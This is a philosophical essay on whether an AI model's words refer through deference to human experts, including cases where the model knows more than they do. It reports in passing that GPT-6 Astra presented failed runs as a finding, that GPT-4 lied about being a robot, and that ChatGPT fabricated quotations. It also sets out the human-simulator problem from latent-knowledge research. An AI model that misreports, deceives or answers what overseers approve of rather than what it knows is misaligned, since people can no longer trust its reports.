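# Semantic deference when an AI system knows more than the expert community

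## How words depend on experts, and what changes when the learner knows more

Semantic deference is the practice of using a word to refer to whatever other people, usually experts, refer to with it. A man who buys a gold ring may be unable to tell gold from brass, but he still means gold when he asks for it. On one influential view, this is because jewellers and chemists can tell the difference and he leaves the matter to them. Philosophers of language developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how people talk about things they could neither define nor recognise. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their words from human writing, and several philosophers have proposed that a model's words refer through the same kind of deference. The proposal is easiest to accept when the people who supply the words know more than the model, which is no longer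 the case on some subjects.

### Reference, content and metasemantics

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, or kind of thing, that it picks out. In "The evening star is a planet", an example from *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), the name "evening star" refers to a particular celestial body, and the sentence is true because that body is a planet. Content is what a sentence, a belief or some state inside a machine presents as the case. The belief that the earth moves has the content that the earth moves, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that this belief is true if and only if the earth moves. Reference therefore contributes to content, and content and the facts together determine whether a sentence or belief is true.

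Metasemantics is the theory of why a word or an internal state has the content it has. It is a semantic fact that "gold" refers to gold, and a metasemantic theory explains which habits, intentions, causal links or social arrangements make it so. Nothing in the sound of the word ties it to the metal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that any set of sounds or marks has infinitely many possible interpretations, and that usage varies by place (a "boot" is footwear in Canada but may be a car's luggage space in Britain). The dispute over language models is mostly metasemantic. Everyone agrees that a chatbot printed the string "gold", but people disagree about what, if anything, connects that string to the metal.

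### Gold, elms and beeches

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam argued against the natural theory that the concept a speaker associates with a word determines what the word applies to. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and had the same concept of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he used the words, "elm" applied to elms and "beech" to beeches. If his concept had fixed the reference, both words would have applied to the same trees.

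Putnam used a thought experiment to answer a defender of the theory who might say that some unnoticed difference in his mind separates the two words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet very like this one except that the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped. His molecule-for-molecule duplicate there is in the same state of mind but means beech when he says "elm". Whatever fixes the word's reference must therefore lie at least partly outside the speaker's head.

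Putnam compared a linguistic community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others sell them, and a few can tell whether a piece of metal really is gold. The wearers need the word "gold" but not the test, because they can consult an expert when in doubt. The community as a whole can therefore recognise gold, although most of its members cannot. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour and hypothesised that every linguistic community has at least some words that work this way. Many other words, such as "chair", need no specialists, and "water" needed none before chemistry. Where the labour is divided, the state of the whole community fixes what a word applies to, rather than anything the average speaker acquires in learning it.

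Putnam denied that gold is whatever the experts call gold, and his reason is important when an AI system is involved. Suppose nobody in Archimedes' day could have distinguished a piece of metal, X, from gold, but a modern laboratory can. Archimedes would have applied the Greek word for gold to X. On Putnam's view he would have been wrong, because the word applied to whatever had the same hidden structure as the ordinary local samples, and the tests of the time were only a fallible guide to that structure. On the rival view, the word meant whatever passed the tests then in use, so Archimedes would have been right about X and the word has since changed its meaning.

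Putnam's case against the rival rests partly on what Archimedes would have accepted. Without knowing any modern theory, Archimedes could have seen X separate into two metals when melted, or vaporise at an unexpected temperature. He would eventually have suspected that X was not gold, and if told about the difference in structure, he would have agreed that it was not. Putnam openly assumed that later science describes the same things as earlier science and describes them better. Without that assumption, there is no particular reason to judge Archimedes' words by modern chemistry. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that what a word refers to can depend on differences that the best experts of its day cannot detect. In 1750 no chemist could have told water from a lookalike liquid of different composition, but Putnam held that "water" already referred to H₂O.

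### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's examples concern words. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point to thoughts, with an argument in three steps.

The first step describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis: that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

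In the second step, we imagine the same patient in a different community. From birth to the moment he reports his fear, he has the same body, pains and inner monologue, and he hears and speaks the same words at the same times. But in this community, physicians, dictionary-makers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

The third step is to work out what this second patient believes. In his community the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. He therefore lacks the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. He uses the same sentence to express a different belief, which may well be true. The two patients are alike in every respect that doesn't involve their communities, so the difference in what they believe has to come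 from those communities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls the resulting position social externalism, the view that the contents of a person's beliefs and intentions depend essentially on the norms of the surrounding society.

### Believing the experts and borrowing their words

Burge's patient takes two things from the doctor at once, some information about his thigh and a correction to his use of a word. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, pull these apart. Epistemic deference, in their definition, is roughly a policy of giving high credence to what the experts say about a subject. Semantic deference is roughly a wish to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use the word. (Cappelen and Deutsch deny that reference requires deference, and deny that Putnam or Burge ever said it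 did, but the distinction is useful whoever is right about that.)

Their paper mentions an arthritis specialist who speaks only Mandarin, and also people who refuse on principle to defer to experts. A single example could combine the two: an English-speaking patient who believes nothing his local doctors tell him about his disease, but believes everything the Mandarin-speaking specialist says through an interpreter. When he complains that the local doctors are wrong about arthritis, he wants to be talking about the disease they treat, so he uses "arthritis" for whatever they use it for. He therefore defers to them semantically but not epistemically. His deference to the specialist is only epistemic, because she has never used the English word and so has no usage for him to borrow.

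### Where a language model gets its words

A language model starts with random parameters and acquires its vocabulary by predicting human text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of writing. Given "The cat is on the", it might predict "mat". Training compares each prediction with what the human author wrote and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, over billions of steps. The resulting model is fluent but has no built-in preference for truth. In a later stage, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt by standards such as helpfulness and honesty. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and its scores guide further training of the first. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as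 programs that must pass a set of tests or proofs that a computer can verify.

These forms of training tie a model to human opinion to different degrees. A model that learns to predict text is trained to match what people wrote, and one that learns from ratings is trained to produce what people approve of. A test suite or a proof checker scores output without regard to either. A model can score well there by a method that no author in its training text described, while still using those authors' words. Prediction alone may also teach a model more than any one expert knows, if only because no expert has read so much, but it is on checkable tasks that a model can most clearly learn something nobody believed before.

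### The inversion

Ordinary learners, such as apprentices, get their words from people who know more than they do, and are wise to adopt most of those people's beliefs as well. Now suppose a model knows everything the experts know about some subject, and also some things that none of them knows. Where its well-founded conclusions conflict with theirs, it no longer has reason for epistemic deference, because it has already taken account of whatever evidence their opinion provides. But it still learned "gold" and "arthritis" from text written by those experts and by people who relied on them. In this inversion, the party that knows more is also the one that borrowed the vocabulary.

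Putnam's Archimedes example is the nearest precedent. Modern chemists, who are better informed than Archimedes, also keep the old word "gold" and correct the old belief about it. But chemists are a community with textbooks and assay offices, and they can settle among themselves what counts as gold, whereas a model may be alone in what it knows. Putnam could also appeal to what Archimedes would have conceded after a demonstration. If the experts cannot follow a model's reasoning even when they see it, nobody can say with much confidence what they would concede.

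In Burge's example, a patient claims to have arthritis in the thigh, a mistake the patient could have corrected with any dictionary. If a model that is better at medicine than any doctor reported that a patient had arthritis in the thigh, the sentence alone would not show whether the model had made the same mistake, had discovered that the process doctors know from inflamed joints also occurs in muscle, or had come to use "arthritis" for a new category of its own.

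By late 2026, AI systems knew more than the expert community about some problems. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which Anthropic's model Claude had helped find (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they had a readable account of why. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, which reduces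 the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright.

The words in this case gave no trouble because experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly that statement. Since people had settled what the statement meant, the machine-checked proof only had to settle whether it was true. "Arthritis" has no formal definition of that kind, and on Putnam's account none of the tests for gold is a definition of "gold" either.

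Experts are still ahead on other work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the everyday tasks of the research organisation Epoch AI and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, which the staff count as failure because a person who handed in such work would have to redo it. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. Whether a model knows more than the experts therefore depends on the subject, and the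 same model can have good reason to believe them on one question but no good reason on another.

### Three questions

Suppose an AI model has worked out that a batch of metal differs in structure from gold, even though every assayer passes it as gold. To ask whether the model's "gold" means gold is to ask more than one question at once, and these questions need separate answers.

One question is what the model's public words refer to, such as whether "gold" in its output applies to the batch. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the output has no literal meaning. When a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she has spoken of an animal or of sports equipment, even if everyone else can see that the thing in the window is the other kind of bat. They argue that models have no such intentions, so nothing determines which interpretation is correct. They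 accept that people can still form true beliefs from what a model prints. The argument is strongest for ambiguous words, and "gold" in an assay report is much less ambiguous than "bat". But Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every word, because they hold that no convention applies without intentions. Millière and Buckner are less sure that models lack intentions entirely. They cite a test in which GPT-4 wrote to itself that it should hide being a robot and then told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, though they call this an anecdote.

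A second question is what the model's internal states represent. Some pattern of activity inside the model distinguishes the batch from ordinary gold, and another may group the two together. Either pattern might represent the metal itself, the verdict an assayer would give, or a property for which people have no word. Knowing what the printed word refers to does not settle which. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms although nothing in his head singled them out, and a model's "gold" could likewise refer to gold while the internal state that prompts the word tracks what assayers say.

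Suppose a person asks a model "Is this gold?" about a sample that assayers would judge to be gold but that the model has worked out is not. In research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, a system that answers "yes" because the assayers would is called a human simulator, and one that reports what the model has worked out and answers "no" is called a direct translator. If "gold" refers to the metal itself, "no" is the true answer, but training that rewards whatever the assayers approve of will still favour "yes".

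## The view that the human community still fixes what the model's words mean

If a model works out that a batch of metal is not gold, the simplest account is that its word "gold" means what people mean by it. The model learned the word from people, and finding out more about the metal did not change the word's meaning. This account claims both that a model can borrow a meaning and that it keeps that meaning however much it learns.

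### A name learned from one false sentence

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue for the first claim with the example of a student called Luke. Luke first hears of the mathematician Peano in a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He then texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. His statement is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Apart from trivia, such as that people call this man "Peano", everything Luke believes about him fits Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would have said something true about Gödel. Something else must link his word to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen think it is the word's natural history, the chain of uses that leads from Luke's text back to the man.

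Suppose some ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand. Their pattern does not refer to Peano, because no such chain connects it to him. Now suppose a language model trains on Luke's article and prints the sentence. The model has had no contact with Peano and cannot tell him from Gödel, but neither can Luke, so ignorance alone can't stop the model's word from referring. Sceptics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, whose shapes do not determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories of referential use, which connect them to things whether or not the model can recover those histories.

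They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Luke inherits the name because he belongs to a speech community, and a model might not belong in the relevant way. As evidence that models do belong, they point out that models converse in apparently ordinary ways. They compare models to a man called Izzy, isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, who learns to write through a screen connected to his brainwaves. Most people would say that Izzy had joined the community and that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

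Extending Luke's story is enough to support the second claim. If Luke became the best logician alive and discovered that the article was wrong, he could truly say that Peano did not prove the theorem. He would still be talking about Peano, and it is hard to find any point in his education at which the name could have started to refer to someone else. A model that starts from what people wrote about gold and ends up knowing more about it than they do seems to be in the same position.

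### Sharing concepts with a chatbot

Luke's case concerns words, but Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that some machines could also share human concepts. As Mandelkern and Linzen summarise his position, externalism (the view that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head) supports this conclusion for chatbots but not for bare language models, because the two have different functions. The function of GPT-3, an early language model, was to continue text, so it needed to represent words such as "skin" and "rash" but not skin or rashes. A medical chatbot's function is to diagnose its user, and its success depends on the state of the user's skin, so it needs internal states that concern skin.

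On Butlin's account, such a chatbot could acquire the human concept of a rash by deferring to people who use the word. The clearest sign of deference is a disposition to change one's usage to match theirs. If the chatbot called a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a "tattoo" and the user corrected it, it should stop calling it that. Butlin expected chatbots to do this because a system that used words in its own way would do its job badly. It does not matter much that a chatbot has never had a headache, since people share plenty of concepts they only partly understand.

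Deference is only one of the routes Butlin considered. In *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2016) explain shared meaning partly by historical links between uses of a word, and a chatbot's uses could have such links too. A chatbot could also rely on people as detectors. If one of its internal symbols became active whenever users reported headaches, the symbol could come to stand for headaches.

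The line between chatbots and language models is less clear than this argument requires. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when the earlier stage accounts for most of what the model can do. But the argument applies better to current assistants than it did to GPT-3, because developers now train them on many tasks besides continuing text.

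### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reduce the argument from Luke to a principle they call Weak Deference. If a user picks up an expression by interacting with a linguistic community that has a history of applying it to certain things, then the user's uses have the same conventional meaning as the community's. The principle does not require any attitude on the user's part.

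Saul Kripke, whose work on names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, required that a person who receives a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. He did so to rule out cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The owner got the name from a community that uses it for the emperor, so Weak Deference implies that the owner's "Napoleon" refers to the emperor, which it plainly does not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have this deferential intention and so cannot borrow reference.

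Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection. They agree that some intention may be necessary, but argue that it is at most an implicit intention to go along with how the community uses the word. It cannot be an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Nor can it require thoughts about reference or speech communities, because children use names without any. Luke has this intention, but ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

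Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the intention can be implicit. In their version of the story, Lucy reads about Peano on a web page. Her deference consists in having acquired from that page a concept that explains her later uses of the name. If she then called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept, and what she meant on a given occasion would depend on which concept explained that use. They doubt that anything in a model could play this role, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or cricket.

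That is true only of the first step of processing. Grindrod explains that the transformer architecture behind current models replaces each word's initial vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, and repeats this through many layers. Mandelkern and Linzen cite an experiment on BERT, an early model of this type, in which the resulting vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense. A model could therefore be in one state when it writes about the emperor and another when it writes about the aardvark, and the difference could explain what it writes next. This is much of what borrowing requires on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intention.

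They also argue from an imagined community whose language has the same grammar as English but a wildly different interpretation. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly have exactly the same internal settings. This shows that the settings alone do not fix what the words mean. It does not show that the model's words are meaningless, since Putnam's twins on Earth and Twin Earth are also alike on the inside, and nobody infers that theirs are.

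Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that words need intentions behind them to be meaningful. They hold that social conventions and the mechanics of language production give a chatbot's sentence its ordinary meaning, and that even people sometimes produce words that don't match what they have in mind. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, describes a man who confuses the words "courgette" and "cucumber". He says that there are courgettes in the fridge, thinking of the cucumbers he put there, and what he says is false.

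Stone and Stojnić also discuss an exchange in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, and quoted lines from them that she had never written. We can call the quotations fabricated only if we take the sentences to mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. But readers who pretend this reach the same verdicts about which sentences are false, so the dispute matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the batch is gold. The aardvark case refutes Weak Deference as Hattiangadi and Schoubye word it, but not a version that adds the lightweight intention, or something in a model with the same function.

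### Why "water" does not mean oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, raises a different objection: a word's history cannot explain what it refers to, even when people use it. An explanation often has to show why one thing happened rather than another. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. Still, if John has paresis and his friends José and Maryan do not, saying that John had untreated syphilis and they didn't explains this because it identifies a difference between him and them.

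The same standard applies to reference. The word's history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, the lookalike liquid on Twin Earth, because people on Earth developed the word around H₂O and never encountered XYZ. But that history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since every sample of water that anyone ever named also contained oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could repair the account. Whenever chemists say "water" in the presence of H₂O, they are also in the presence of oxygen. One could count only pure samples, but chemists ask for drinking water like everyone else. Counting only their scientific conversations would require explaining how ordinary speakers manage to defer to just those. Usage also varies inside the laboratory. A chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept any liquid made mostly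 of ordinary H₂O, while one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes means something stricter.

This is a good objection to the idea that history alone fixes reference, but it is less damaging to the idea that models borrow their meanings. Something about human practice makes "water" refer to H₂O rather than oxygen, and it did so before any model was trained on the word. The model only has to inherit the result. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had referential intentions, or if reference needed no deference (as Cappelen and Deutsch hold), but doubts that either condition is met.

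The oxygen problem limits the meaning a more knowledgeable model can inherit from human usage. If human habits of sorting and naming help to select H₂O from among the candidates for what "water" refers to, a word may have no definite reference where those habits don't favor one candidate. Suppose a model distinguishes two kinds of sample that no chemist has ever had reason to separate. There may be no fact about which of them the old word covers, and the model's extra knowledge would not change that.

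### Correcting experts in their own words

On the borrowing view, a model can use "gold" for whatever assayers use it for without sharing their mistakes. If it tells them that a batch they passed is not gold, it defers to them semantically but not epistemically, like a patient who uses medical terms as his local doctors do but believes nothing they tell him.

*Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* describes the disposition to defer as a readiness to follow the community's norms and accept correction when one's use and understanding of a word plainly do not match common practice. A model can have this disposition and still reject the assayers' verdict on a particular batch. Butlin's sign of deference can't be the stricter requirement that a system apply a word exactly where experts would. Under that requirement, a model that knows better than the assayers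 does not defer to them, and the logician Luke could not use "Peano" to correct the article that taught him the name.

If the model shows the assayers its evidence, they might say that they were wrong and the batch is not gold. Or they might say that the trade has always counted such metal as gold and that the difference in structure doesn't matter to them. In the second case, a deferring model would withdraw its claim that the batch is not gold and say that it is gold with an unusual structure. A model that kept insisting the batch is not gold would have begun to use the word in its own way. So a model can show semantic deference even if it takes nothing on the experts' authority, provided that the experts can follow the evidence.

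Butlin's reason for expecting deference also applies better to some of a model's words than to others. A medical chatbot that used "rash" in a private sense would confuse its patients and fail at its job. But a model working towards an answer that a computer will check could use a word in a private sense in its intermediate reasoning and still give an answer that passes. On this argument, the human community does more to fix what a model's words mean when it is talking to people than when it is reasoning towards an answer.

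### Where deference stops

Thuns discusses François Recanati's Groundedness Thesis, which holds that a deferential use of an expression is grounded only if someone at the far end of the chain of deference uses the expression without deferring. The members of a sect might believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", each assuming that somebody else understands the phrase, when nobody does, not even the guru. The phrase then has no meaning for them to defer to, and their belief is neither true nor false.

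If patients and models both borrow "arthritis" from rheumatologists, something must also fix what rheumatologists mean by it. Andrew Woodfield showed why their own understanding of the disease can't do this, using the example of a boy called Alf who learned the word "synecdoche" from a schoolteacher. The teacher wrongly applies it to all metonymies, but synecdoches are only one kind of metonymy. Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, a linguist tells him that it contains very few, and Alf accepts the correction. If Alf had borrowed the teacher's understanding, he would have been talking about metonymies, and he and the linguist would never have disagreed.

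Thuns concludes that Alf defers to the teacher only epistemically. Both Alf and the linguist defer semantically to the community of experts in rhetoric, and the linguist would change her usage if those experts gave her reason to. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, make the same point about a teacher who has mastered the definition rather well but still defers to the best experts.

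It is therefore doubtful that chains of deference must end in speakers who defer to nobody. In *Reference and deference*, Woodfield (2000) holds that a rational person is always disposed to defer if there is good reason. Scientists who work together on a disease may defer to one another indefinitely, each on a different aspect of it. According to Thuns, the Groundedness Thesis could survive only if people could defer to an idealised future community, and he thinks this is too much to accept. That proposal would favour a model that knew more than today's experts, since the model might resemble the future community more closely than they do.

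Without the proposal, a model does not take the experts' place just by knowing more than they do. The Mandarin-speaking specialist in the earlier example may know more about arthritis than any English-speaking doctor, but she has no say in what the English word means. A model would gain a say if doctors began to use "arthritis" for whatever the model used it for. If the model also used it for whatever the doctors did, they would risk repeating the sect's mistake. They would avoid it as long as something outside this loop of deference, such as the inflamed joints of actual patients, still constrained them both.

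Such a shift could happen without anyone choosing it. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) describe how people take up phrases and distinctions from machine-written text, repeat them and build them into institutions. They cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. On their account, the models' output has no authority of its own, because a usage becomes a norm only when people and institutions take it up. If models used "arthritis" a little too broadly and doctors absorbed the habit, the word would eventually have a broader meaning, and the community would still have fixed that meaning even though the change came from the models.

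For some words, the chain of deference may end in a thing rather than a person, as Putnam's account of "gold" implies. On that view, no expert has final authority over the word's meaning, so a more knowledgeable model has no such authority to take over. It is just better than the chemists at investigating the substance they were all talking about. This account suits "gold" and "water" but not "synecdoche" or "subpoena", which refer to things with no hidden structure to discover. A model might find that lawyers apply their definition of a subpoena inconsistently, or recommend a better one, but it could hardly discover that they had all been wrong about what a subpoena is. Experts' authority over a word is therefore most secure where a superhuman investigator would have the least to discover.

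Grindrod holds that contact with a thing anchors the word for it, drawing on Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers can recognise the bearer of a name and interact with it, and so add information to the practice. Consumers use the name by relying on information already in the practice. Everyone alive, including the greatest Aristotle scholar, is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", so expertise does not make someone a producer. Grindrod classes language models as consumers only, dependent on the people who maintain the link between word and world. A model that had surpassed every metallurgist through reading and calculation alone would still be a consumer of "gold". But a model that ran its own assays would be in contact with the metal, and I see nothing in Evans's distinction that would prevent it from being a producer.

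### Names that a model invents

The borrowing view does not account for names that a model coins itself. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had called him that. A harder case for the borrowing view is a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe the picture. Lederman and Mahowald had not established how reliably models could do this, but if they can, earlier usage could not explain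 the reference, because the parts did not exist until the model drew them.

The problem is most serious for people who think of a model as something like a library or a photocopier, because an invented name has no original to copy. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the machine made the copy by accident. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's new sentences can get their meaning in a similar way, from familiar words and the intelligibility of the training text.

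Perhaps some person's intentions supply the missing reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- **The people who rate a model's answers during training.** Models that never went through this stage also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the task well enough.
- **The model's makers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its readings to count as temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another build the same model to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be strange if only the first model's names referred.
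- **The user who asks for the name.** A random process could have produced the same request, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but a reader could equally well understand words that the wind had blown into the sand, and those refer to nothing.

A defender of borrowing could also say that the invented name is short for a description in borrowed words. But suppose GPT-4 had got several facts about Robespierre wrong, so that the description fitted another revolutionary better. If "Marion Starlight" would still have referred to Robespierre, the description cannot fix the name's reference, just as Luke's one belief about Peano did not fix the reference of "Peano".

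Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. They argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should count novel reference as some evidence that models have intentions. If they are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection to borrowing loses its main premise. But then the model itself, rather than the community, would fix what some of its words mean.

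A model may be slow to coin a name where people already have a word. *Would you still call this Dax? (2026)* tested whether models that process both images and text would adopt made-up names for objects. They did so most readily for novel objects and least readily for familiar ones, where GPT-4o Mini in particular preferred the existing label. The experimenters supplied the names, so the study did not test whether models invent their own, but it does suggest that a model which discovered a new disease among cases that doctors call arthritis might go on calling it "arthritis". Readers would then have no sign that it meant anything new. If the model coined a name instead, doctors could borrow the name from it and use it for the new disease before any of them could diagnose it, as Luke used "Peano".

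## The view that causal history fixes meaning without deference

The dispute over Luke and "Peano" is largely about what kind of intention he needs to borrow the name. Cappelen and Deutsch say he needs none. On the position they call pure externalism, a word's reference depends on causal and historical links among speakers and between speakers and the world. A speaker who stands in those links shares the word's reference whether or not he defers to anybody. If this is right, a model that knows more than the experts can stop deferring to them without changing what its words refer to.

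Cappelen and Deutsch deny that ordinary speakers must defer to experts in order to use certain words competently. They also reject a requirement they find in Kripke, that a speaker must intend to use a word with the reference it already has. They think both requirements bring back the idea that speakers must share some attitude, which externalism had rejected. Kripke argued that people can all refer to Gödel without sharing any particular belief about him, and Cappelen and Deutsch see no reason why they should have to share an attitude towards experts or other speakers instead.

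### What Putnam and Burge wrote

Putnam and Burge are usually credited with the idea of semantic deference. McKinsey, for example, retells the arthritis story with a patient called Oscar, who "defers to his doctor's linguistic authority". Cappelen and Deutsch reply that the word "deference" does not appear in either philosopher's famous paper and that neither argument needs the idea.

They find two claims in Putnam. The first is that a person can use "gold" competently without being able to recognise gold, and the second is that the community as a whole can recognise it. They accept the first but doubt the second, since people used "COVID" before anyone could recognise every case. Neither claim requires someone buying a ring to have any attitude towards assayers. Putnam writes that the buyer can "rely on a special subclass of speakers", but they take him to mean relying on specialists to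 find out whether a ring is gold, which is epistemic deference and has no bearing on what "gold" means.

They point out that Burge simply stipulates that "arthritis" has a wider use in the second community. The argument would work equally well with a name, in a case that involves no experts. Suppose Max knows almost nothing about a man called Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had been given the name and taken the job instead, everything might have seemed the same to Max, but he would have been thinking about the twin.

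Burge's text mostly supports them. The patient gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, but the comparison between the two communities ends earlier, when he first reports his fear. Burge remarks that the patient could have died at that moment, in which case he would never have accepted a correction. But he might still have been disposed to accept one, and the argument does not show that this disposition is irrelevant. Burge also describes the second community by how physicians, dictionary-makers and informed laymen use the word. Better-informed speakers may therefore help to set the standard use, even if patients need no attitude towards them.

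### Three candidates for the expert

Anyone who thinks experts fix the meaning of "arthritis" has to say which experts, and Cappelen and Deutsch consider three candidates:

- **An expert on the disease.** The Mandarin-speaking specialist is one, and she has no say in what an English word means.
- **An expert on the word.** A linguist may know its etymology and syntax but be as confused about the disease as any patient. Nobody proposes that patients defer to linguists.
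- **An expert on both.** This is more or less an ordinary English-speaking doctor.

The third candidate looks the most promising, but even an English speaker can know a disease well and misunderstand its English name. A world authority on arthritis who learned English late might think that the word covers conditions outside the joints. Native speakers could make similar mistakes if they used a Latin term in their serious work and "arthritis" only carelessly. One could count only the experts who use the word correctly, but that requires a standard of correct use that doesn't depend on those experts.

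A superhuman model could know more than all three candidates and still misuse the word "arthritis". It might understand inflamed joints better than any rheumatologist and, having read more English than any lexicographer, know more about how people use the word. Suppose it came to understand the disease mainly from Chinese and Spanish clinical records, and then applied "arthritis" to inflamed tendons when writing in English. It might do this even though it could give the correct definition when asked. For a pure externalist, the model's "arthritis" would still refer to arthritis, and what it wrote about the tendons would be false. Its medical knowledge would give it no special authority over the English word.

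The circularity argument is less effective against a whole profession. If every rheumatologist misused "arthritis" for long enough, the misuse would become the correct use. A defender of experts could therefore say that the profession's practice over time fixes the meaning, even though individual doctors can depart from it. But pure externalists could accept this too, because this account gives the profession a causal role without requiring patients to defer to it.

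### Speakers who do not defer

Cappelen and Deutsch's main argument relies on cases of people who fail to defer to experts. Some people distrust doctors and treat religious gurus as the authorities on arthritis. Others know who the experts are but misunderstand what deferring to them would involve, or refuse to defer because they regard experts as part of a system of repression. All of these people can still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. We can say that the gurus' followers have false beliefs about arthritis only if they are talking about it.

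Some words, such as "tall", have no experts, and other words could lose theirs. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, people would still have been able to talk about quotation. Similarly, if capable models did all the rheumatology and people stopped training for it, there would eventually be no human experts on arthritis, but patients would presumably still mean the same thing by "arthritis".

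Deference is not enough for shared reference either. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, Max cannot make his own sentence "I own a dog" mean that he owns a cat just by intending to mean what Bob means. This is true even if Bob knows more about both animals. Likewise, one doctor could not change the meaning of "arthritis" by deciding to mean whatever a model meant by it.

Some defenders of deference can avoid most of these examples. In Sainsbury's view (2025, *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*), deferential intentions hold together the practice of using a name, but nobody has to identify an expert. A speaker can defer to any other user of the name, and defers to what that user refers to rather than to their opinions. Someone who overhears a conversation in a pub about a certain Louis can ask what Louis did next, and the question will be about Louis XIII even if the speaker doesn't know that Louis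 was a king.

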